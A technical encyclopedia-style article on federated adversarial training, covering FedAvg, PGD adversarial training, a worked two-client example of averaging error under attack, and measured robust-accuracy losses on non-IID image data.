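# Federated averaging with adversarially trained clients: convergence and the averaging of robust updates

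## What is federated averaging with adversarially trained clients?

Federated averaging with adversarially trained clients, usually called federated adversarial training (FAT), is a method for training one machine-learning model on data from many owners without sharing it, while making the model's answers harder to change through small, deliberate changes to an input. In federated averaging, a server repeatedly averages copies of a model that phones, hospitals or companies have each trained on their own data. In adversarial training, a model learns from inputs that an algorithm has altered to raise the model's error. Most experiments on FAT use image classifiers and small benchmarks, especially CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour photographs in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

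### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging (FedAvg) with mobile phones in mind. Phones hold photographs and typed messages that would make good training data but are often too private, or too bulky, to copy to a data centre. In their scheme each device that holds data is a client. A round starts when the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model. Each client then trains its copy by stochastic gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly takes a small batch of its examples and nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. It sends the resulting weights back, and the server averages them:

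$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{N_k}{N}\, \theta_k^t$$

Here $\theta_k^t$ is client k's weights after local training in round t, $N_k$ is the number of examples that client holds, and N is the total number of examples across the K participating clients. A client with twice the data counts twice as much in the average. The average becomes the starting point of the next round. The procedure runs for T rounds, and the examples stay on the clients throughout.

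If every client took one gradient step on all of its data, the average would equal one gradient step on the pooled data, since the weighted average of the clients' gradients is the gradient of the pooled loss. FedAvg gives up this exact match by letting each client take many steps between averagings, which reduces the number of communication rounds. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB/s or less, to take part only while charging and on wi-fi, and to join only a few rounds a day, whereas computation on a small local dataset is negligible by comparison. On CIFAR-10, divided at random among 100 clients, FedAvg with five local passes per round reached 80% accuracy after 280 rounds. Ordinary gradient descent needed 18,000 updates, each of which would have required its own round in a federated system.

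Averaging weights seems to work better when the models start from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit classifiers that had started from different random weights, the result was bad. When both classifiers started from the same weights and then trained on different data, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. FedAvg always meets this condition, because every client begins the round from the server's model. Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, repeated the test with two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and found the same thing on both clean and perturbed images. However, with a very large number of local passes per round, a language model that McMahan and colleagues trained on Shakespeare's plays stopped improving or diverged.

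### Adversarial examples and the robust loss

An adversarial example is an input that a model misclassifies even though it differs very little from one the model classifies correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph by shifting the pixels by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. When they allowed larger changes on MNIST, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They argued that these errors occur because thousands of tiny pixel changes, all pushing the output in the same direction, add up to a large change.

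Training on federated data gives no protection against this. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured 85.81% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for an ordinary federated model and 0% under attack, compared with 94.26% and 0% for a centrally trained model. The attacker does not need the victim's weights. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) found that perturbations computed on other models often reduced the accuracy of undefended federated models to below 1%. The weights are also easy to get in a federated system, because the server sends them to every participant.

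Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the defence into an optimisation problem. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within a small neighbourhood of each example, the robust loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

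Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss, and δ a perturbation that can change each pixel of x by at most the radius ε. This is a minimax problem in which the attacker performs the inner maximisation and the trainer performs the outer minimisation. If the robust loss is low enough, no permitted perturbation can make the model misclassify typical data.

For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

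$$x^{j+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{j} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{j}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient is taken with respect to the image, with the weights fixed. Its sign at each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by the same amount α in that direction. Using only the sign makes sense because the limit ε applies to each pixel separately, so taking smaller steps on pixels with small gradients has no benefit. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the usual 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2. Seven such steps could move a pixel by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. On MNIST they took 40 steps. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is the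 special case of a single step of size ε.

This recipe could fail if PGD gets stuck at a poor local maximum, or if the gradient at an approximate maximum is the wrong one to train on. Mądry and colleagues tested the first possibility by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses, though rare, much worse points could still exist. The second concern relates to Danskin's theorem, which shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the robust loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here because common networks are not smooth and PGD's maximum is not exact, but the robust loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

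### The combined algorithm

Plain FAT puts the PGD attack inside each client's local training and leaves the server's rule alone. Shah and colleagues write it as a general framework, with FedAvg as the simplest choice of averaging rule. One round runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current global model to the clients.
2. Each client draws a batch from its own data and runs m steps of PGD on every image in it, against its own local copy of the model as that copy stands at that moment.
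3. The client updates its weights by one gradient step on the perturbed batch.
4. The client repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made E updates. (Experimenters usually count E in epochs, that is, full passes over the local data.)
5. The client sends its weights to the server.
6. The server averages the weights in proportion to the clients' data and starts the next round.

Each client computes the attack in step 2 from its own data and its own copy of the weights. The copies differ after the first local update, so from then on each client trains against a slightly different attack.

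Most of the extra work is in step 2. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does the weight update. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the same count per step for their own version of PGD. With m attack steps, an update therefore takes about m + 1 passes in each direction instead of one, or eight with the seven-step attack and 41 with the 40-step one. Each message to the server stays the same size, but training may need more of them. With five clients, skewed CIFAR-10 data and one local epoch per round, Shah and colleagues saw ordinary FedAvg converge within 300 rounds and the adversarial version in about 800. Combined with a seven-step attack, that ratio would mean roughly 21 times the computation on each client. FedAvg's founding assumption that local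 computation is negligible therefore seems much weaker here.

Some designers reduce computation by setting m = 1. *SAFE* (2026), a federated system for brain-computer interfaces, uses FGSM on the grounds that clients have little computing power. This saves a lot of computation but can eliminate the robustness that the training is meant to provide. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger radii, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to them and had no resistance to PGD. At small radii, FGSM is more defensible because its single step lands close to where PGD would.

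### Clients with different data

McMahan and colleagues call client data IID (independent and identically distributed) when the examples are in effect assigned to clients at random, so that each client's loss equals the overall loss on average. When the data is non-IID, a client's loss may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss. Real users' data is non-IID because people photograph different things and have different handwriting. Researchers mostly simulate label skew, a form of non-IID data in which clients hold the classes in different proportions. McMahan and colleagues simulated it crudely by sorting MNIST by digit, cutting it into 200 pieces and giving two to each of 100 clients, so that most clients had only two digits. Work on FAT generally uses one of two more adjustable schemes.

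One way to split the data among K clients uses a skew percentage s. Shah and colleagues divide the classes equally among the clients as "majority" classes, then give each client s% of the examples from every other client's majority classes and (100 − (K − 1)s)% of the examples from its own. With CIFAR-10, five clients and s = 2, each class's majority client receives 4,600 of the 5,000 training images, and every other client receives 100. Each client therefore holds 9,200 images from two classes and 800 from the remaining eight. Setting s = 20 would give all five clients the same number of images from each class.

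The other scheme draws each client's class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of proportions. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, controlled the skew with a single number, the concentration parameter. Each client holds a single class as the parameter approaches zero, and the clients become identical as it grows. Even with ordinary training, FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 30.1% at their most skewed settings, compared with 86.0% for a centrally trained model. Adversarial training tends to increase the accuracy lost to skew. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) describes the Dirichlet split as common practice and treats a concentration parameter of 0.5 as severe skew. The adversarial-training experiments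 in *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026) use values as low as 0.1, with ten clients and 100 rounds.

"Non-IID CIFAR-10" can refer to different ways of splitting the data, so accuracies from the percentage scheme and the Dirichlet scheme are not directly comparable. The percentage scheme gives every client some examples of every class, and no two clients have the same majority class. A Dirichlet draw can leave a client with no examples of some classes, and another draw with the same parameter produces a different split.

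### Measuring robustness

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attack has perturbed them, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. An attack can miss harmful perturbations that exist, which makes measured robust accuracy an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty (PGD-20).

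PGD has weaknesses that more steps do not fix. Croce and Hein point to its fixed step size and to the loss it usually maximizes, cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish to exactly zero when a model is extremely confident. PGD then has no direction to move in, and the model looks robust. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer (FAB), and one that uses random search and no gradients (Square Attack). The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. On 49 models from published defences, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the difference exceeded ten percentage points. Robust accuracy fell by only three points for the model of Mądry and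 colleagues, from 47.04% to 44.04%, but from 31.4% to zero for another defence.

The same effect appears in federated models. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, tested plain FAT on label-skewed CIFAR-10 and reported 58.13% natural accuracy, 40.06% under FGSM, 32.56% under PGD-20 and 29.17% under AutoAttack. The eleven-point gap between FGSM and AutoAttack is larger than the two to five points of robust accuracy that their improved method gained on that dataset. Papers still use the term "robust accuracy" inconsistently. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) reports a "robust accuracy" of 65.41% on CIFAR-10 for a centrally trained model, measured under FGSM. Zhang and colleagues average over four attacks, including FGSM, which gives a higher figure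 than counting the worst result for each image.

### Origin, and another meaning of "robust"

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, described their work as the first known steps towards combining federated averaging with adversarial training. Their clients perturbed only part of each batch, then trained on the sum of the clean and adversarial losses. Goodfellow and colleagues had already given the two losses equal weight in 2014. In the published formula, every client mixes its own batches, although Zhang and colleagues later described the proposal as adversarial training on some clients and ordinary training on others. Papers now use the name FAT both for training on mixed batches and for training on fully perturbed ones. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data*, set out the basic method with mixed batches, while Shah and colleagues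 perturb every example.

Federated adversarial training worked at once in an easy setting, where 51 clients held equal shares of the data, took part in every round and perturbed half of each batch. Robust accuracy under PGD was 35.59% on CIFAR-10, against 38.58% for central training, and 90.92% against 92.76% on MNIST. The gap was larger on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, at 69.41% against 80.35%. Zizzo and colleagues then turned to FE-MNIST, which divides handwritten characters in 62 classes among 3,500 simulated users. Training failed to converge there whether the clients perturbed half of each batch or all of it. It converged when they perturbed 10% for the first 200 rounds and 80% afterwards, reaching a robust accuracy of 33.69%, against 37.21% for central training. Under a longer attack with 40 random restarts, robust accuracy on FE-MNIST dropped by a further 10 to 20%, for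 reasons the team had not yet worked out.

Zizzo and colleagues also asked whether robustness to perturbed inputs can coexist with robustness to malicious clients. A paper that calls its federated model "adversarially robust" may mean either one. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) uses "adversarial attack" for anything that degrades a federated model's performance, and divides such attacks by when they happen. An evasion attack comes after training, when someone feeds the model a perturbed input; adversarial training defends against this. A poisoning attack comes during training, when a malicious client corrupts its data or its update. In the worst case, called Byzantine, the client can send the server arbitrary values. The usual defence is to replace the average with something less sensitive to outliers, such as a median. Having one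 protection does not guarantee the other. A model that honest clients trained in the ordinary way can have zero accuracy under PGD, and a single Byzantine client can stop plain averaging from converging even if all the other clients train adversarially.

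## What does averaging compute when each client attacks its own model?

Adversarial training is meant to minimise the robust loss of one model, with every attack aimed at that model. In plain federated adversarial training (FAT), averaging serves this goal exactly if each client takes a single exact gradient step per round. If clients take several steps, each one attacks its own local weights, and the averaged model can converge to a point other than the minimum of the global robust loss.

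### The attacks separate by client

Suppose a single attacker could choose the perturbations for all N training examples at once, knowing everyone's data. It would gain nothing over K attackers who each work on one client's data:

$$\max_{\text{all }\delta_{k,i}}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k} L(\theta, x_{k,i}+\delta_{k,i}, y_{k,i}) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}\,\rho_k(\theta)$$

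$$\rho_k(\theta)=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x_{k,i}+\delta, y_{k,i})$$

Here $x_{k,i}$ is the i-th input on client k, $y_{k,i}$ its label, $\delta_{k,i}$ its perturbation, and $\rho_k$ the client's robust loss. The two sides are equal because each perturbation appears in exactly one term of the sum and has its own limit ε, so the attacker's choice for one input doesn't restrict its choice for another. The global robust loss is therefore the average of the clients' robust losses, with the same weights $N_k/N$ that FedAvg gives to the clients' models. Each client can compute its robust loss from the current model weights and its own data, without sharing its perturbations.

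Some methods for federated minimax problems keep one inner variable for all clients and average it at the server along with the model. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* argues that this is ill-posed for adversarial training. Each perturbation belongs to a particular input, and clients hold different inputs and different numbers of them, so one client's perturbations can't be sensibly matched with another's. The paper tests this on a language model that sorts bank customers' questions by intent, with a small noise-generating network as the attacker. When each client kept its own generator, accuracy on the worst-off client was higher than when the server averaged the generators (38.18% against 34.09%), but mean accuracy was slightly lower (54.50% against 55.60%). These accuracies were measured on unperturbed text, so they are only indirect evidence about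 robustness.

The separation fails if the attacker has to use the same perturbation on every image. The attacker must then compromise between clients, so it can't reach a higher loss than separate attackers would, and clients would have to coordinate to find the worst case.

### One exact step per round

Each client still needs the gradient of $\rho_k$, which contains a maximum. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, supplies it. For one example, write $g(\theta,\delta) = L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ and let $\phi(\theta)$ be the maximum of $g(\theta,\delta)$ over the set S of allowed perturbations. As Mądry and colleagues state the theorem, it has three conditions:

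- S is nonempty and compact, which is true of all perturbations within radius ε.
- g is differentiable in θ for every δ in S.
- The gradient $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$ is continuous in θ and δ together.

Then φ has a slope in every direction h, given by

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \sup_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ contains every perturbation that attains the maximum. If only one perturbation δ* attains it, φ is differentiable and $\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$.

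The client finds the worst perturbation, holds it fixed, and differentiates the loss as if the perturbed image were ordinary training data. The worst perturbation changes with the weights, but this has no first-order effect on the maximum loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives the same rule for a sum over training examples, which is the form a client needs.

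Now let every client take one such step, from the same weights, on all of its data and with the same learning rate η. The server's average is

$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}\big(\theta^t - \eta\nabla\rho_k(\theta^t)\big) = \theta^t - \eta\nabla\rho(\theta^t)$$

If each client takes one gradient step on its own robust loss using all its data, averaging the resulting models gives one gradient step on the global robust loss. McMahan and colleagues used the same algebra for ordinary training, and Danskin's theorem extends it to adversarial training. If clients use random batches instead, the equality holds on average.

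Real clients run PGD, which finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, with one step per round, plain FAT makes the same update as a central trainer who runs the same PGD attack on the pooled data, because every client attacks the same weights. Federation then inherits the flaws of central adversarial training and adds none. (Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch, breaks the match, since a client's batch has different statistics from the pooled one.)

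One of those inherited flaws is a corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from Danskin's theorem. According to this corollary, stepping against the gradient at any exact inner maximiser lowers the robust loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gives a counterexample. The original proof shows that the robust loss rises along the gradient, but the loss need not fall in the opposite direction, because a different maximiser may determine the slope there.

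A model with a single weight illustrates this. It predicts wx, with squared loss ½(wx − y)², and has one training example, x = 1 and y = 2. At w = 2 the prediction is perfect. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can move x to 1.5 or 0.5, which changes the prediction to 3 or 1, and both choices give a loss of ½. The gradient is 1.5 for the first perturbation and −0.5 for the second, so a gradient step would lower w in the first case and raise it in the second. Either step would increase the robust loss, because w = 2 minimizes it.

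Inexact attacks cause a different problem. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a version of Danskin's theorem that covers non-smooth networks but still requires at least one optimal perturbation. The paper describes a one-layer network in which a suboptimal perturbation produces a gradient of zero, so training stops. Mądry and colleagues argued that when an attack finds only a local maximum, that point is still the global maximum of some smaller set of perturbations, so training should at least make progress against an attacker confined to that set.

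It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues built a method that computes a proper descent direction. On CIFAR-10, in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, it raised robustness faster than PGD training early on. PGD training did better in networks with batch normalisation and ReLU, the usual non-smooth activation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

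### Several steps per round

One step per round keeps the update exact but uses a lot of communication. In Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, the corresponding method for ordinary training has every client compute all its gradients at the server's model. Clients can't drift apart, but beyond a certain point extra local computation brings no benefit, because it only makes the same single step more precise. FedAvg spends that computation on moving the local models instead. With E local updates per round, the average becomes

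$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{E-1}\nabla\rho_k(\theta^t_{k,j})$$

where $\theta^t_{k,j}$ is client k's model after j updates in round t. Every term is a correct gradient of one client's robust loss at that client's own weights. But after the first update the clients' weights differ, so the sum is no longer the gradient of the global robust loss at any one model.

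Ordinary FedAvg has this problem too, but adversarial training adds to it because the training data also change as the local model changes. Shah and colleagues measured more drift in deep networks under adversarial training than under ordinary training. They suggest that a client's adversarial examples become highly tuned to its own data and model, and that training on them pushes the models further apart.

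### A two-client example

Take the one-weight model again, and give each of two clients a single example. Client 1 holds (x = 1, y = 2) and client 2 holds (x = 2, y = 1). Shifting x by at most ε shifts the prediction by at most ε|w|, and the worst shift is the one that moves the prediction further from y. The robust loss is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|wx - y| + \varepsilon|w|\big)^2$$

For ε = 0, client 1's loss is ½(w − 2)², with its minimum at 2, and client 2's is ½(2w − 1)², with its minimum at 0.5. For ε = 0.5 and w between 0.5 and 2, the two losses become ½(2 − 0.5w)² and ½(2.5w − 1)². The attack puts a kink in each curve at its lowest point, but the minimisers stay at 2 and 0.5 for any radius below 1.

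If both clients train to convergence, they therefore return 2 and 0.5 whatever model the server sent, and the average is 1.25 in every round. The global minimiser, however, changes when ε rises from 0 to 0.5. For ε = 0, the two gradients cancel when (w − 2) + 2(2w − 1) = 0, which gives w = 0.8. For ε = 0.5, they cancel when −0.5(2 − 0.5w) + 2.5(2.5w − 1) = 0, which gives w = 7/13, or about 0.538.

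| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' minimisers | 2 and 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 |
| Average of the two | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Global minimiser | 0.8 | 0.538 |
| Average loss at the global minimiser | 0.450 | 0.779 |
| Average loss at 1.25 | 0.703 | 1.602 |
| Excess loss from averaging | 0.253 | 0.823 |
| Size of each client's gradient at the global minimiser | 1.2 | 0.865 |
| Curvature of the clients' losses between 0.5 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 0.25 and 6.25 |

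The excess loss from averaging more than triples under attack. Robust losses are larger overall, but the excess also grows relative to the best achievable loss, from 56% to 106%. It grows because the distance between 1.25 and the global minimiser increases from 0.45 to 0.71, and because the average loss curves more steeply around its minimum (3.25 instead of 2.5). At ε = 0.5 the server would do much better to discard the average and keep client 2's model, whose average robust loss is 0.781. In a related result, McMahan and colleagues note that when clients train to convergence and average once, the average is in the worst case no better than a model trained on one client, even with convex losses and IID data.

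Shah and colleagues expected the global model to approximately minimise the global robust loss after enough rounds. In this example it never does, because every round ends at 1.25.

The error can appear before the clients converge. Suppose both start at the global minimiser for ε = 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1. Client 1's worst input is 0.5 and client 2's is 2.5. Their gradients are −0.865 and 0.865, so one step takes them to 0.625 and 0.452, and the average is still 0.538. Client 2 is now below 0.5, and its prediction is too low instead of too high. Its worst input therefore switches from 2.5 to 1.5, and its gradient changes sign. If the clients take a second step before averaging, both move up, to 0.709 and 0.500, and the average becomes 0.605, a shift of 0.066 over the two steps. In the same test with ε = 0, starting from 0.8, the average after two steps is 0.818, a shift of 0.018.

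Having clients attack the server's model once at the start of the round and then keep those perturbed inputs fixed is much worse here than having each client attack its own model. Training to convergence on the fixed inputs 0.5 and 2.5 would take the clients to 4 and 0.4, and their average of 2.2 has an average robust loss of about 5.5. Averaging the perturbations wouldn't work either, because −0.5 and +0.5 average to zero and both clients would be back to ordinary training.

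The size of the clients' gradients at the global minimiser is a common measure of how much clients disagree. Patel and colleagues call its root mean square ζ⋆, which is zero if one model is optimal for every client. In the table's row of gradients, ζ⋆ falls from 1.2 to 0.87 under attack, even though client 1's prediction error grows from 1.2 to 1.73. It falls because each gradient is the input multiplied by the prediction error, and the attack halves client 1's input. The lower ζ⋆ therefore doesn't show that averaging has become safer.

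Curvature explains what ζ⋆ misses. Without an attack, the global minimiser is the average of the clients' minimisers weighted by curvature: (1 × 2 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.8. One local step respects these weights, because the client with the steeper loss takes proportionally larger steps. With more steps, the steep client reaches its minimiser and stops, while the flat one keeps going, so the weights become more equal. Patel (2025), in *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, derives where the process settles for quadratic losses. With one weight and clients of equal size, the formula is

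$$w_\infty = \frac{\sum_k c_k w_k^*}{\sum_k c_k}, \qquad c_k = 1-(1-\eta a_k)^E$$

where $w_k^*$ is client k's minimiser and $a_k$ its curvature. For this example with ε = 0 and η = 0.1, FedAvg settles at 0.80 with one local step per round, about 0.96 with five and 1.20 with twenty. It approaches 1.25 as E grows. Patel also bounds the gap between this point and the true minimiser by a product of two quantities, the difference in the clients' curvatures and the distance between their minimisers, so the gap disappears if either is zero.

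The formula doesn't apply directly at ε = 0.5, where the losses have kinks, but comparing curvatures still gives the right direction. The attack widens the ratio of curvatures from 4 to 25. Patel and colleagues measure curvature differences with a second quantity, τ, which limits how fast a client's gradient can move away from the average gradient as the weights change. In the example, the attack doubles τ from 1.5 to 3 on the interval between 0.5 and 2, though no finite τ holds on the whole line because the gradient jumps at the kinks. Patel and colleagues also show that a bound on ζ⋆ alone, however small, is never enough to prove that several local steps beat one.

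*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) describes a quadratic problem in which the clients' gradients can differ by any amount without slowing FedAvg down. Similarly, if both clients' losses here had the same curvature, the plain average of their minimisers would be the global minimiser, however far apart those minimisers were.

We can't infer from an example with one weight and two data points how often this happens in neural networks. But the example shows that inner maximisation can make averaging more harmful while ζ⋆ falls, so a small ζ⋆ is weak evidence that averaging adversarially trained clients is safe.

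### Can the weights of robust networks be averaged at all?

The one-weight model has a convex loss, so the averaged model's loss cannot be higher than the average of the clients' losses. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and McMahan and colleagues warn that averaging their weights could produce an arbitrarily bad model.

In a test with two clients, Shah and colleagues found that two adversarially trained models can average well. Each client held an IID part of CIFAR-10 and trained adversarially from the same starting weights, producing weights θ₁ and θ₂. The researchers then measured the loss of wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₂ on the whole training set for values of w from −0.2 to 1.2, using both natural and adversarial images. Intermediate mixes had significantly lower loss than either client's model on both kinds of image. In their later experiments, federated training with five clients, IID data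 and one local epoch per round came within half a percentage point of central training in both natural and adversarial accuracy.

The interpolation test was easy, with only two clients and no skew. It also measured loss on the training set, so part of the improvement might come from each client's model having seen only some of those images. Shah and colleagues plotted only models with a common initialisation, so their test doesn't show how much that initialisation contributed.

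Other work suggests it contributes a great deal. Swapping a network's hidden neurons, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks that start from different random weights may therefore learn similar features in different positions. If neuron 1 detects wheels and neuron 2 detects wings in one network, and the positions are reversed in the other, averaging the weights gives two neurons that each respond to a mixture of wheels and wings.

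*Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) tested this explanation on adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks. The paper looks for a path through weight space that connects two robust networks and stays robust along the way. Even a curved path trained to keep the robust loss low ran into a barrier, where both clean and robust accuracy dropped. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's greatly reduced the barrier in robust accuracy, and the paper attributes most of that barrier to differences in neuron order. FedAvg avoids much of this problem because its clients start each round from the same weights, so their neurons begin in matching positions.

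A shared start works best once the network is partly trained. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a standard test in which researchers train two copies of a network from the same weights but with different random noise, such as a different order of batches, and check whether the loss rises along the straight line between them. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reviews such experiments and reports that the loss almost never rises along this line when both copies start from the same partly trained model. After the first few rounds, FedAvg is in roughly this situation, though its clients also differ in their data and, in FAT, in their attacks.

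Averaging can still work when models train against different attacks. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) starts from a single robust classifier and fine-tunes copies of it against different kinds of perturbation, such as those with a limit on the change to each pixel or on the total change. On CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, interpolating between the copies' weights gave models that balanced the different kinds of robustness. This is probably the closest centralized counterpart to FAT, since each copy trains against its own attack but all of them start from the same robust model.

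Averaging has worked less well when one of the models isn't robust. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) found that averaging independently trained ordinary and robust models fails. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found a barrier in robust loss on the path between an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. The 2022 failure could be due to the models' different starting points as much as their different training, so it doesn't show what would happen in a federation where only some clients train adversarially.

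None of these tests checks whether the clients should be weighted equally. With IID data and equal shares, each client's robust loss is close to the global robust loss, so there is little reason to favour either client. With skewed data, there can be a reason to give one client more weight. In the two-client example, the best mix of the converged models gives client 1 a weight of 20% without an attack and under 3% with ε = 0.5. FedAvg gives it 50% in both cases because the clients hold the same amount of data.

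## How much accuracy is lost on non-IID data, and why?

On IID data, plain FAT usually comes close to central adversarial training. On label-skewed data, it loses a further three to fourteen percentage points of robust accuracy in most experiments, and with the most extreme splits the model does little better than guessing. Part of this loss comes from label skew itself, which also lowers FedAvg's accuracy without adversarial training. The loss grows when the models are averaged less often. Many researchers also believe that the clients' separate attacks make their models diverge. There is some evidence for this, but nobody has yet separated the effect from overfitting.

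### The first measurements, from 2021

Shah and colleagues ran the comparison that later papers build on. They adversarially trained networks on five non-IID clients, with one local epoch per round and a ten-step PGD attack. They used Network-in-Network (NIN) and VGG-9 for CIFAR-10, and a smaller network for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. They also trained each network centrally and on IID clients, and repeated every run with ordinary training.

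| Accuracy in % (central / IID / skewed) | NIN, CIFAR-10 | VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, natural | 88 / 87 / 78.5 | 91 / 90 / 86 | 87 / 86.5 / 82.5 |
| Adversarial training, natural | 75 / 74.5 / 67 | 75 / 75 / 68.5 | 84.5 / 84 / 84 |
| Adversarial training, robust | 42 / 42 / 36 | 44 / 44 / 36 | 72 / 72 / 58 |

IID clients lost almost no accuracy, but skewed data lowered robust accuracy by six points on NIN, eight on VGG-9 and fourteen on EMNIST. The EMNIST split was the most skewed, because each client received only 0.1% of the images in other clients' majority classes, compared with 2% on CIFAR-10.

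Training was also slow. The CIFAR-10 run took about 800 rounds instead of 300. On EMNIST, the adversarial version converged in 40 rounds with two clients, 150 with five and 250 with ten, while its robust accuracy fell from 64.5% to 58% and then 56.5%. NIN with ten clients still hadn't converged after 1,400 rounds. These runs don't separate the effect of more clients from the effect of more skew, because under this scheme a CIFAR-10 client has five majority classes when there are two clients and only one when there are ten. When Zhu and colleagues later trained on 10, 20, 25 and 50 clients, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 31.2% and 33.0%, so adding clients doesn't always reduce it.

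### Later measurements

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). They used five clients for the first two datasets and twenty for CIFAR-100.

| AutoAttack accuracy in % (natural accuracy in brackets) | Central | IID | Skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.48 (66.47) | 33.96 (69.35) | 29.20 (57.45) |
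| SVHN | 70.93 (92.39) | 70.08 (93.52) | 66.54 (91.24) |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.42 (35.81) | 12.99 (32.65) | 12.22 (35.19) |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the pattern matches the 2021 results. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell 2.4 points from central training to IID clients, and only another 0.8 with skew. Zizzo and colleagues had already found a larger gap between central and IID training, eleven points, on Fashion-MNIST. Zhu and colleagues also trained on 455 clients from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and reached 57.62% natural accuracy and 22.20% under PGD-20. There is no central or IID run for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the low accuracy comes from differences between clients.

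On skewed CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose, peaked and then dropped markedly in the later rounds, while a centrally trained model showed no comparable drop. At ε = 8 (on the 0–255 scale), the last model's robust accuracy was 13.06 points below the best one's. That gap is more than twice the loss from skew in the table above, so when training stops can matter more than how the data is split.

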